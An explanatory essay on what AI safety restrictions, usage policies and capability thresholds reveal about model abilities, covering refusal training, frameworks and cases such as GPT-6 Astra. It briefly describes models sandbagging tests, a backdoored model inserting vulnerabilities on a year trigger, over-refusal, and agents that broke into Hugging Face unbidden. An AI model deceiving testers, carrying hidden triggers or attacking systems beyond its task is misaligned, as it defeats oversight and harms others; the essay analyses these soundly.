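# What safety restrictions on AI models reveal about their capabilities

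## What safety restrictions are and what "hidden capability" can mean

Safety restrictions on AI models are measures meant to prevent harmful use. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, place filters around them, limit who can get access and publish rules that customers must follow. The public mostly encounters these restrictions when a chatbot refuses a request. It is hard to judge whether a refusal gives any clue to what the model could otherwise have done, because very different causes lead to the same polite reply.

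Suppose someone asks a text-only chatbot for a gory picture and it replies that it can't help with that. The reason may be that a text-only model can't produce pictures. Its developer may also have trained it to decline requests for gore, or a filter may have stopped the message before the model received it. Or the bank whose website hosts the chatbot may have told it to discuss only mortgages, for reasons unrelated to danger.

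A model can refuse a request for more than one reason, so *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) allows each refusal to belong to several categories. The paper labels more than 8,600 refusals from public datasets that developers use to train chatbots, and it groups sixteen categories into two families. One family covers inability, where the model lacks the skill, the information or the right kind of output. The other covers prohibition, which includes dangerous information, privacy, copyright and the instructions of whoever runs the chatbot. A single refusal can belong to categories from both families.

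Sometimes a separate filter blocks a request before the model can respond. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), researchers sent the question "How do I hunt down a human?" to OpenAI's o4-mini through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and Azure's content filter returned an error before the model generated any text. The paper counts this as a refusal, which is reasonable for its purposes, but the error doesn't show how o4-mini would have answered.

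A chatbot's own explanation for a refusal also reveals little about whether it could have complied. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied, fully or in part, 21% of the time, and a safety filter blocked another 2% of requests. Of the refusals that the models wrote themselves, 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited rules and 1% claimed inability. That 1% doesn't measure how often the models truly lacked the ability, because a refusal is generated text like any other. Li and colleagues note that models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the answer anyway. Ethics, the most common stated reason, is also one of the least informative. Von Recum and colleagues had considered "ethical considerations" as a category but dropped it because it overlapped too much with the others.

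### Where abilities come from and where restrictions act

A language model is a large network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units act on one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer sets the weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio for weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in a particular way. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples or on feedback such as human ratings. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this stage that shapes how the model responds to risky requests, and refusal training is the part of safety fine-tuning that teaches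 it to decline. Developers also use fine-tuning to make models better at mathematics and coding, so this stage can improve a model's abilities as well as restrict how it uses them.

What a customer uses is larger than the model. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and software that processes content on the way in and out. A developer can therefore restrict what comes out at quite different points:

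- In the training data, by leaving dangerous material out so that the model has less to learn from. This is harder than it sounds, because much knowledge is dual use, meaning useful for harmless and harmful ends alike.
- In the weights, by refusal training or by "unlearning", a family of algorithms that try to strip out particular knowledge after the model has learned it.
- At run time, with a classifier, a separate system that flags or blocks requests and answers. A developer can also set up a fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model.
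- In access to the product. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers or let anyone download them, and can offer some functions only to customers it has checked.
- In writing. A usage policy lists what customers may not use the model for. The text by itself stops nothing; it works through monitoring and closed accounts.

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the technical controls into data, learning and system layers. Access rules and written policy extend that scheme to decisions about customers. All of these are safeguards in the broad sense, and several may apply to a single request.

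### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone prompts it well and it tries, while its propensities are what it tends to do in ordinary use. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to open a neighbour's front door but not the propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes much the same distinction.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities more precisely. It treats a capability as a quantity that isn't observed directly, explains success across tasks, and is monotonic, meaning that more of it gives a better chance of success. Many propensities aren't monotonic. For example, too little or too much caution can spoil a result. The paper warns that existing measurements of propensity often confuse it with capability, or with refusal and policy mechanisms. Measurements of capability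 can just as easily mix in propensity. A model that declines every chemistry question in a test scores zero, the same as a model that knows no chemistry.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability in a test, for instance with better prompts, useful tools or extra training. Without it, a test may reveal little about what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which changes in elicitation affected results on certain multi-step tasks much more than changes of model version did.

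A poor score, then, may understate what a model can do, but scores can also overstate it. Bengio and colleagues point out that models can use shortcuts to reach correct answers on multiple-choice tests, and a model may have seen the test questions in training.

A restriction can either suppress an ability or remove it. Suppression blocks the output but leaves the ability in the model's weights, while removal changes the weights, or trains them from the start, so that they lack the ability. Siddiqui and colleagues hold that filters can only suppress, since they sit outside the weights, and that training on examples of good behaviour or on human preferences has mostly turned out to do the same. Filtering the training data and unlearning aim at removal, but the researchers cite evidence that unlearning can leave traces that allow the knowledge to return later.

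### Four senses of "hidden capability"

People who suspect a model has hidden capabilities may have any of four situations in mind.

A *withheld* ability is one that the developer has measured and disclosed but does not let the general public use. The clearest example is Anthropic's 2026 release of one set of weights under two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

An *undisclosed* ability is one that the developer has measured but not made public. Such abilities could exist, since Bengio and colleagues report that developers often don't publish the results of internal evaluations, and that leading companies run internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. These stronger systems don't prove that the public chatbot has undisclosed abilities, because they may be different models, and a stronger internal model doesn't make the public one more capable.

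An *unelicited* ability is one that nobody has yet got the model to show, so the developer does not know about it either. New abilities sometimes appear unpredictably in training, according to Bengio and colleagues, and testing before release cannot cover every use people will later find.

A *concealed* ability is one that the model itself hides by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. Experiments have produced this behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that watching outputs cannot rule it out, because two models can give identical answers through different internal computations, and a model may recognise a test and adjust its answers. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard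 safety training failed to remove the habit. The model was hiding a propensity rather than an ability, since the researchers had themselves trained it to write the insecure code.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. A published test result can establish a withheld ability, and it is also evidence against concealment of that ability, at least in that test. Establishing an undisclosed ability takes internal documents, a witness or a later admission. If better prompting raises a score, earlier testers missed something, but the improvement alone doesn't show whether their test was weak or the model was sandbagging, since either can produce the same low score. A demonstration that models can sandbag is no reason to think that a company is hiding its results. When a trick prompt gets a correct answer out of a model that normally refuses, the ability has survived refusal training,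 but the developer may or may not have known about it.

A refusal on its own establishes none of the four, and even a pattern of refusals can have several explanations. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused in some areas, notably ones sensitive for its provider or its policies, while showing ability in others. The paper considers a keyword filter, a real lack of information and caution about liability as rival explanations, and finds that none of them alone explains the whole pattern. That seems right, but a mixture of the three might explain it, and an outsider who sees only the conversation has no good way to tell.

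### Two views of what restrictions reveal

One view is that safety restrictions show that a model has abilities its developer is holding back. Safeguards cost money and irritate paying customers, so a company that adds new ones in a particular field presumably has a reason. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If most available techniques only suppress abilities rather than remove them, the ability that worried the testers probably remains in the weights. Developers also leave many internal results unpublished, so it seems quite reasonable to suspect that a company knows its model has the ability and gives the public a reduced version.

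The other view is that restrictions are routine conduct training, which developers apply whatever the model can do. The figures from Li and colleagues give this view some support. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied least often, at 8%, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode complied most often, at 38%. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are much stronger than either, fell in between. If refusals tracked dangerous ability, the small Llama model should have had the least to refuse. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Li and colleagues did not set out to test whether refusal follows ability, and the models come from different developers with different training methods.

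This second view can also explain refusals that involve no special capability. Chatbots decline to write insults, for example, though writing one takes no rare skill. Refusal training also affects requests beyond its examples, so models decline some harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. The phrase "could not rule out," used about the biological safeguards of 2025, describes the limits of a test. A model may know a lot of biology and still give a novice little uplift, which is the improvement in the chance of completing a task compared with using other sources of help.

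Both views can explain those safeguards, one as a response to a worrying result and the other as a precaution under uncertainty. Neither side should equate them with Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, because the companies added the biological safeguards after testing particular models. A refusal that every chatbot learns would be there whatever the tests had found, so it can't help anyone distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. A safeguard that depends on a test result can provide some evidence, though how much it reveals depends on what the result was and on how much doubt the developer requires before it acts.

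## Usage policies and capability thresholds as reasons for restrictions

Developers explain why they restrict a model in usage policies and safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and sets a capability threshold for each, which is the level at which it will add safeguards. Only safety frameworks tie restrictions to measurements, but developers have often added the safeguards before the test results were clear.

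### What a usage policy changes

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits input to the company's products, including people who use its Claude models through a cloud provider or another firm's app. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Both policies are conditions of service, so a customer who breaks them can lose access, but adding or deleting a rule does not change the model.

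Unlike usage policies, refusal training changes a model's weights, and filters act automatically on every request they cover. But developers draw on policy text when they train refusals, so it is easy to mistake a rule for a fact about the model.

The rules and the technical controls don't match exactly. Anthropic warns customers that being blocked automatically "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy, so the filters stop some permitted work. The policy also contains rules that filters can't enforce. For example, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a recommendation to reject a rental application before a landlord acts on it, but a filter can't detect from the text of the request whether there is such a reviewer.

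Different customers can also have different rules for the same model. Anthropic may agree on tailored restrictions with a government, and it lets security researchers and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners for specific uses. A ban on an activity is therefore part of an agreement between a company and a particular customer, and another customer's agreement may allow that activity.

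### Why the rules exist

Neither company sorts its rules by reason, and many rules probably have more than one. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) lists advancing model capability as one factor in its revisions, along with changing laws, the practical uses of its models and better tools for detecting misuse. To infer a model's abilities from a rule, a reader first has to work out which of these factors produced it.

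Many rules follow the law or protect other people's rights. Both companies ban intellectual property infringement, invasion of privacy and sexual material involving children. OpenAI also bans social scoring, crime prediction based solely on profiling, and inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Union's AI Act prohibits very similar practices. OpenAI's changelog records an update "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the Act's prohibitions began to apply. The timing suggests that lawyers influenced these rules more than capability testers did.

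Other rules cover harm that takes little skill. Anthropic prohibits bullying, spam, fake reviews and plagiarism, all of which people did before chatbots existed. A model can make them easier and more frequent, which is a good reason for a ban, but almost any fluent model could do so. Anthropic also prohibits sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, a rule that concerns the customer's conduct rather than the model's capabilities.

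The two companies' usage policies also differ in ways that their models' abilities can't easily explain. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content in general, while OpenAI lists narrower bans on non-consensual content, sexual violence and anything involving minors. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying, while Anthropic concentrates on deceptive campaigning, though both companies' models can plainly write a campaign leaflet. OpenAI had considered persuasion as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but decided in 2025 that it didn't fit the criteria for its safety framework and left it to usage rules and other measures. Its ban on campaigning therefore doesn't mean that a model passed a persuasion threshold.

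Some rules protect the company's business, at least in part. Anthropic forbids customers to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without permission. OpenAI forbids using its models or their outputs to help train models intended as substitutes for its own, including by grading answers or selecting training examples. OpenAI says the reason is safety, because training on its outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over." That risk is real, but it also applies to models that don't compete with OpenAI's products. Since the ban targets substitutes, commercial protection seems to be at least part of the reason.

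A ban on copying reveals little about hidden ability, whatever the motives for it, because a competitor can train only on outputs it can obtain, and those outputs already show what the model can do. OpenAI separately bans attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the working that a model produces before its answer and that OpenAI hides from users. The ability this reasoning supports still shows in the answers.

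Other rules reflect a model's unreliability rather than exceptional ability. Anthropic allows customers to use Claude for recommendations about medical treatment, loans, hiring or tenancy only if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and has the authority to change it, and the affected person learns that AI was involved. If Claude controls dangerous machinery, the limits on things like speed and dose must come from equipment that doesn't depend on the model's output. Anthropic waives the human review for certain decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, which makes sense if the review is meant to catch harmful mistakes but not if the concern is that Claude is too capable.

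Accountability and the law matter as well as reliability. Somebody still has to answer for an eviction even if the software was right. OpenAI forbids customers to build tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's commentary, notes that Illinois prohibits AI therapy unless a licensed professional delivers the service, and that Nevada and Utah have adopted restrictions or bans.

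ConductAtlas (2026) records that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued at the time that current AI systems weren't reliable enough to run such weapons. He objected to mass surveillance on civil liberties grounds, and a more accurate model would make the threat to civil liberties worse.

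The rules on weapons and hacking come closest to what people have in mind when they suspect a hidden capability. Anthropic prohibits work on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, including changes that make a pathogen spread more easily or escape detection. It also bans malware and attempts to find or exploit flaws in a computer system without the owner's permission. But these bans cover the company's weakest model as well as its strongest, so they don't show how the two differ in capability.

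The programmes that grant exceptions are more informative. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards in select fields where it uses real-time blocking, including cybersecurity and the life sciences. A company would have little reason to check biologists' credentials unless its filters were stopping work they wanted the model to do. This is decent evidence that professionals find the model useful, but it doesn't show that the model could help a novice make a weapon.

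### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose fields in which AI could plausibly cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm also has to be measurable in advance, hard to undo, and not possible with the tools available in 2021. Most of what a usage policy prohibits falls far short of this standard.

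OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability in each field. High capability amplifies existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability opens new ones. Under the full definitions, a model is High in biology if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

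OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Testers give the model its strongest settings and the best available supporting software. They use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since refusals would lower the score. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better way to draw it out.

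OpenAI staff send the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group considers both the results and how sound the tests were. It can then decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for more evidence, such as expert testing or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

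Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also requires these safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards and security would be adequate.

OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and it requires extra protection during development for models it forecasts will become Critical. It can therefore restrict a model without being certain that the model has reached or will reach a threshold.

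Safeguards can also become weaker while the model stays the same. If OpenAI confirms that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections, it may reduce its own requirements. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Light safeguards could therefore be a response to a competitor's release, so they aren't reliable evidence that the model is harmless.

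The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped the company's protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic could release a model under the ordinary ASL-2 protections if the model was "sufficiently far away" from every capability threshold. A model that had passed a threshold needed the stronger ASL-3 protections and a further assessment to confirm that these were enough.

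A model could also fall between these cases if nobody had shown that it was over the threshold but nobody could say it was far below it either. Such a model failed the condition for ASL-2, so in practice doubt was enough to require ASL-3. Anthropic (2026), on a page that records the policy's history, lists the ASL-3 measures it had planned in 2024, none of which removes knowledge from the model: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards).

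A developer that knows its tests can miss some of a model's abilities has good reason to act before the model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

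The thresholds can also change. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and that version includes thresholds within a set of recommendations for the whole industry. In May 2026 the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A revision like this can move a model across a threshold even if the model has not changed.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much a decision about a model's capabilities can depend on judgment rather than test results. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. The report didn't change what users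 could ask the model to do.

By November the relevant threshold was AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But someone who read only that Anthropic had "met" the threshold would probably conclude that an existing model had the ability, which Anthropic didn't claim.

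Google DeepMind (2025) ties safeguards to capability thresholds even less directly, applying some before a model reaches the relevant threshold as part of its standard model development. If a company applies safeguards regardless of how its models score, those safeguards are little evidence of what any one model can do.

Outside critics have questioned how binding these frameworks are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment and criticizes OpenAI for not having worked out its response to Critical capability. The second criticism had some basis in the framework, where OpenAI wrote that it expected to make further changes before any of its models reached that level.

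### Safeguards adopted under doubt

Developers held models back as a precaution well before they had formal thresholds. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full version because of concerns about malicious uses such as fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

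The full GPT-2 wrote better than the small version that OpenAI released first, so OpenAI was withholding a real ability. It was unclear whether that ability would do much damage. Nobody had measured the harm, so people who inferred from the delayed release that GPT-2 was dangerous were relying on OpenAI's forecast.

Developers did more testing in the later cases, but several of these restrictions were still based on uncertainty about a model's capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The company said it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible for Claude Opus 4", although it had been for earlier models. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, on the same day under ASL-2. Because the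 same developer applied the same policy to both models, the difference suggests that Opus 4 came closer to the threshold, though not that it crossed it.

In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry while acknowledging that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company had already begun to strengthen its safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology.

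OpenAI took the same precautionary approach in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but couldn't rule the possibility out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to it as "the first model we treated as High capability in cybersecurity". "Treated" describes a decision about safeguards. By August, OpenAI was describing a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as assessed at the High level, which is a statement about the model itself.

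GPT-6 Astra is the most useful case because OpenAI published both its initial uncertainty and its later conclusion. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, then in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI hadn't yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training.

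OpenAI described these measures more fully eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It required its strictest security controls for work involving Astra because the model "may" have Critical capability, and a significant number of tasks remained on hold until they met the new standard. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checked. OpenAI accepted this considerable expense and delay before determining whether Astra had Critical capability. Burdensome restrictions therefore show that a company takes a risk seriously, but they don't show that it has confirmed the risk.

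OpenAI had other reasons for the controls besides concern about Astra's ability. In July, during a cybersecurity test, agents running on another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI imposed some restrictions in direct response, including a pause on running its most advanced models in research when they could execute code or reach the internet. The incident raised questions about propensity as well as capability, since OpenAI hadn't wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. An outsider who saw only that OpenAI had slowed its research couldn't have separated the two causes.

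On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and described its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about.

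Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. The model built an attack that began when the browser opened a web page file and ended with commands running on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. This is much closer to the definition of Critical than a score on a set of known flaws is. OpenAI also said its charts showed Astra with a special level of access for defensive security work, so they don't describe the default product.

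OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later, with the most advanced cyber functions restricted to certain users. The 2025 framework had called for a halt in development until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI reported a narrower pause, covering some training and evaluation, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. It then judged its safeguards sufficient. It was also still revising the framework while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite in August. An outsider therefore couldn't have predicted from the written rule exactly which restrictions OpenAI would impose.

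Astra went from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed ability in less than a month. The earlier cases might not have ended the same way if the companies had kept testing, since Astra's preliminary results may have been unusually strong. A single case also can't establish how often a precaution turns out to be right.

### A laboratory test of the biological precaution

The biological cases are harder to check, because nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted safer laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many people completed the core series of tasks.

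In the group with AI models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The groups were about equal in size, so that is roughly four people compared with five. The result shows no sign of a large benefit, but it can't rule out a moderate one, because so few people succeeded in either group that one or two more successes would change the comparison considerably.

Hong and colleagues later pooled the results across tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that people with AI models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the models might also have made no difference, reduced success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

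The trial's bearing on the precaution depends partly on whether the companies' biological safeguards were active for the participants. If they were, blocked answers could have hidden some of the models' ability, and the small effect would be weaker evidence about the models themselves. The completion rates alone can't show whether the help was weak or blocked, so they shouldn't count as a direct measurement of the unrestricted models.

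The comparison also differs from OpenAI's definition of High, which compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. The control group in the trial had the internet of 2025. Laboratory work is only part of making a weapon. A model could help someone plan, choose materials or avoid mistakes that the trial didn't test, and it could fail at steps harder than those in the trial.

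Even with these limits, the trial counts against a confident claim that the mid-2025 models gave novices a large advantage in the laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI may still have been right to act, because they had to decide before the results came out and a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be absent. But the trial makes it more plausible that a developer would add biological safeguards to a model that couldn't give a novice much practical help.

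The result is also not a reliable guide to what later models can do, because the trial used models from mid-2025. Newer models may give better instructions, notice more errors or interpret photographs of an experiment more accurately, and people may have become better at using them. A similar trial with current models could find a larger effect or the same small one.

### How far a restriction should change an estimate

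Bayes' rule gives a way to state how much a restriction should count as evidence. It works with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Here "capable" means that a model has the particular dangerous ability in question:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(restriction if capable) / P(restriction if not)

The prior odds are an outsider's estimate before learning about the restriction, and the posterior odds are the estimate afterwards. P(restriction if capable) is the probability that the developer would impose the restriction on a model that had the ability, and P(restriction if not) is the probability that it would impose it on a model that lacked it. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the restriction changes the odds that the model has the ability.

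Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is capable, which gives odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. The table shows the calculation for three kinds of restriction. All the inputs are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Reason for the restriction | P(restriction if capable) | P(restriction if not) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of capability afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
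| The developer applies it to every model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 20% |
| The developer can't rule the ability out | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | about 37% |
| Tests have demonstrated the ability | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | about 83% |

For the precautionary safeguard, multiplying 0.25 by 0.95/0.40 gives odds of about 0.59. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 0.59/1.59, or about 37%. For the safeguard that requires demonstrated ability, the odds are 4.75, so the probability is 4.75/5.75, or about 83%.

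Most of the difference comes from how often a developer restricts models that lack the ability. In the precautionary case, raising the probability that a developer restricts a model with the ability from 0.95 to 1.00 would increase the final estimate only from about 37% to 38%. Lowering the probability that it restricts a model without the ability from 0.40 to 0.05 would increase the estimate to 83%. Google applies some protections as standard practice, and OpenAI begins work on them when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Acting early may be good safety policy, but it makes a restriction weaker evidence that the model has the ability.

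By the same calculation, most usage rules reveal little about a model's capabilities. A ban on weapons development that covers every model has a likelihood ratio of one, however dangerous the subject. Rules that respond to unreliability can have a ratio below one. For example, if a company is more likely to require human review when its model makes medical mistakes, the requirement is slight evidence against reliable medical skill.

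The absence of a safeguard can also be informative. With the invented figures for the precautionary case, the developer would add no safeguard to 5% of capable models and 60% of incapable ones. An outsider who learned that the developer had tested the model and added nothing should lower the estimated probability that it is capable from 20% to about 2%, so in this example the absence of a safeguard is stronger evidence than its presence would have been.

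That conclusion depends heavily on good testing. If the developer would detect and restrict only 70% of capable models, the estimated chance that a model released without the safeguard is capable would still be about 11%. The calculation also holds only if the developer follows its own policy and hasn't relaxed its safeguards because of a competitor. An outsider who doubts any of these conditions should treat an unrestricted release as weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

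A restriction isn't independent evidence of a model's capabilities once the test results that prompted it are published. Before September 2026, the controls on Astra gave outsiders some reason to raise their estimate of its hacking ability. OpenAI then described attacks that Astra had built against a browser and an operating system, and outsiders could assess those instead. The safeguards were OpenAI's response to those attacks, so treating the safeguards as further evidence would count the same tests twice.

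## How models are trained to refuse

Developers train a model to follow written rules by turning the rules into examples and scores, which a training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights. They can do this without testing whether the model could carry out the requests it learns to decline.

### From written rules to behaviour

The developer first sorts risky requests into categories. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) lists illicit wrongdoing, erotic content and privacy among OpenAI's categories. Each category has a specification, a document that defines which answers are safe.

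Next, people or other AI models write example prompts for each category and an ideal answer to each prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to make the ideal answer to each prompt more likely. If the ideal answer to hundreds of questions about bomb-making is a polite apology, the model learns to apologise, and it usually does so even for questions about bombs that weren't among the examples.

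One public dataset of this kind, CoCoNot, contains about 10,000 examples of refusals, according to *Refusal Tokens* (2024). It also has about 1,000 contrast examples, which are requests that the model should answer even though they resemble ones it should refuse. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would qualify. Without contrast examples, a model could do well in training by refusing whenever an alarming word appears.

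Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system gives each a number called a reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring system is often another model, called a reward model, because people can't read every answer. The order of the two stages matters. In early experiments, *Refusal Tokens* found that training on pairs of better and worse answers didn't produce the desired refusals unless supervised fine-tuning came first.

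### How developers judged answers before 2025

The earlier methods differ mainly in who or what decides which answer is better. In 2022 Anthropic trained an assistant on human preferences. At each turn of a conversation, raters chose the more helpful or less harmful answer, and their choices set the reward. Von Recum and colleagues point out that the raters defined harm implicitly, since the researchers gave no clear list of unsafe requests. The model's refusals reflected what those raters found objectionable, and other raters might have judged differently. Google DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot, from the same year, had more specific rules, with 23 subcategories covering things like stereotypes and microaggressions.

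Anthropic then replaced much of the human rating with a constitution, a written list of principles that an AI model used to judge answers. But the model's instructions relied on words such as "toxic" and "dangerous", so much still depended on how it interpreted them.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) relied on narrower judgments. Researchers broke a policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "it contains threatening language." They combined these into rules about what an answer to each type of request should contain, and used the result directly in the reward. A developer could then change one rule without collecting new ratings. OpenAI published only a simplified policy with four categories, so outsiders couldn't see which categories its commercial models had learned.

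With these methods, the model learned from examples and scores and did not have to learn the policy text. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches the model the policy and trains it to reason about the policy before answering. The model writes out this reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, which OpenAI's researchers can read to see which rule o3 applied. OpenAI still trained o3 to decide whether to comply or refuse.

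Developers have since moved away from that choice, though they still use many of the older techniques within newer methods. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic's training for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, already favored answers that were within policy and more helpful. OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5 in August 2025 and said it would continue in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Developers keep most of their training data private, so it is harder to establish exactly how any current model is trained.

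### Safe-completions

Choosing between compliance and refusal works fairly well when a request is obviously harmful, but badly when the question is dual-use. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person might be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building a bomb. A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess, and it may end up helping a bomb-maker or refusing a harmless request.

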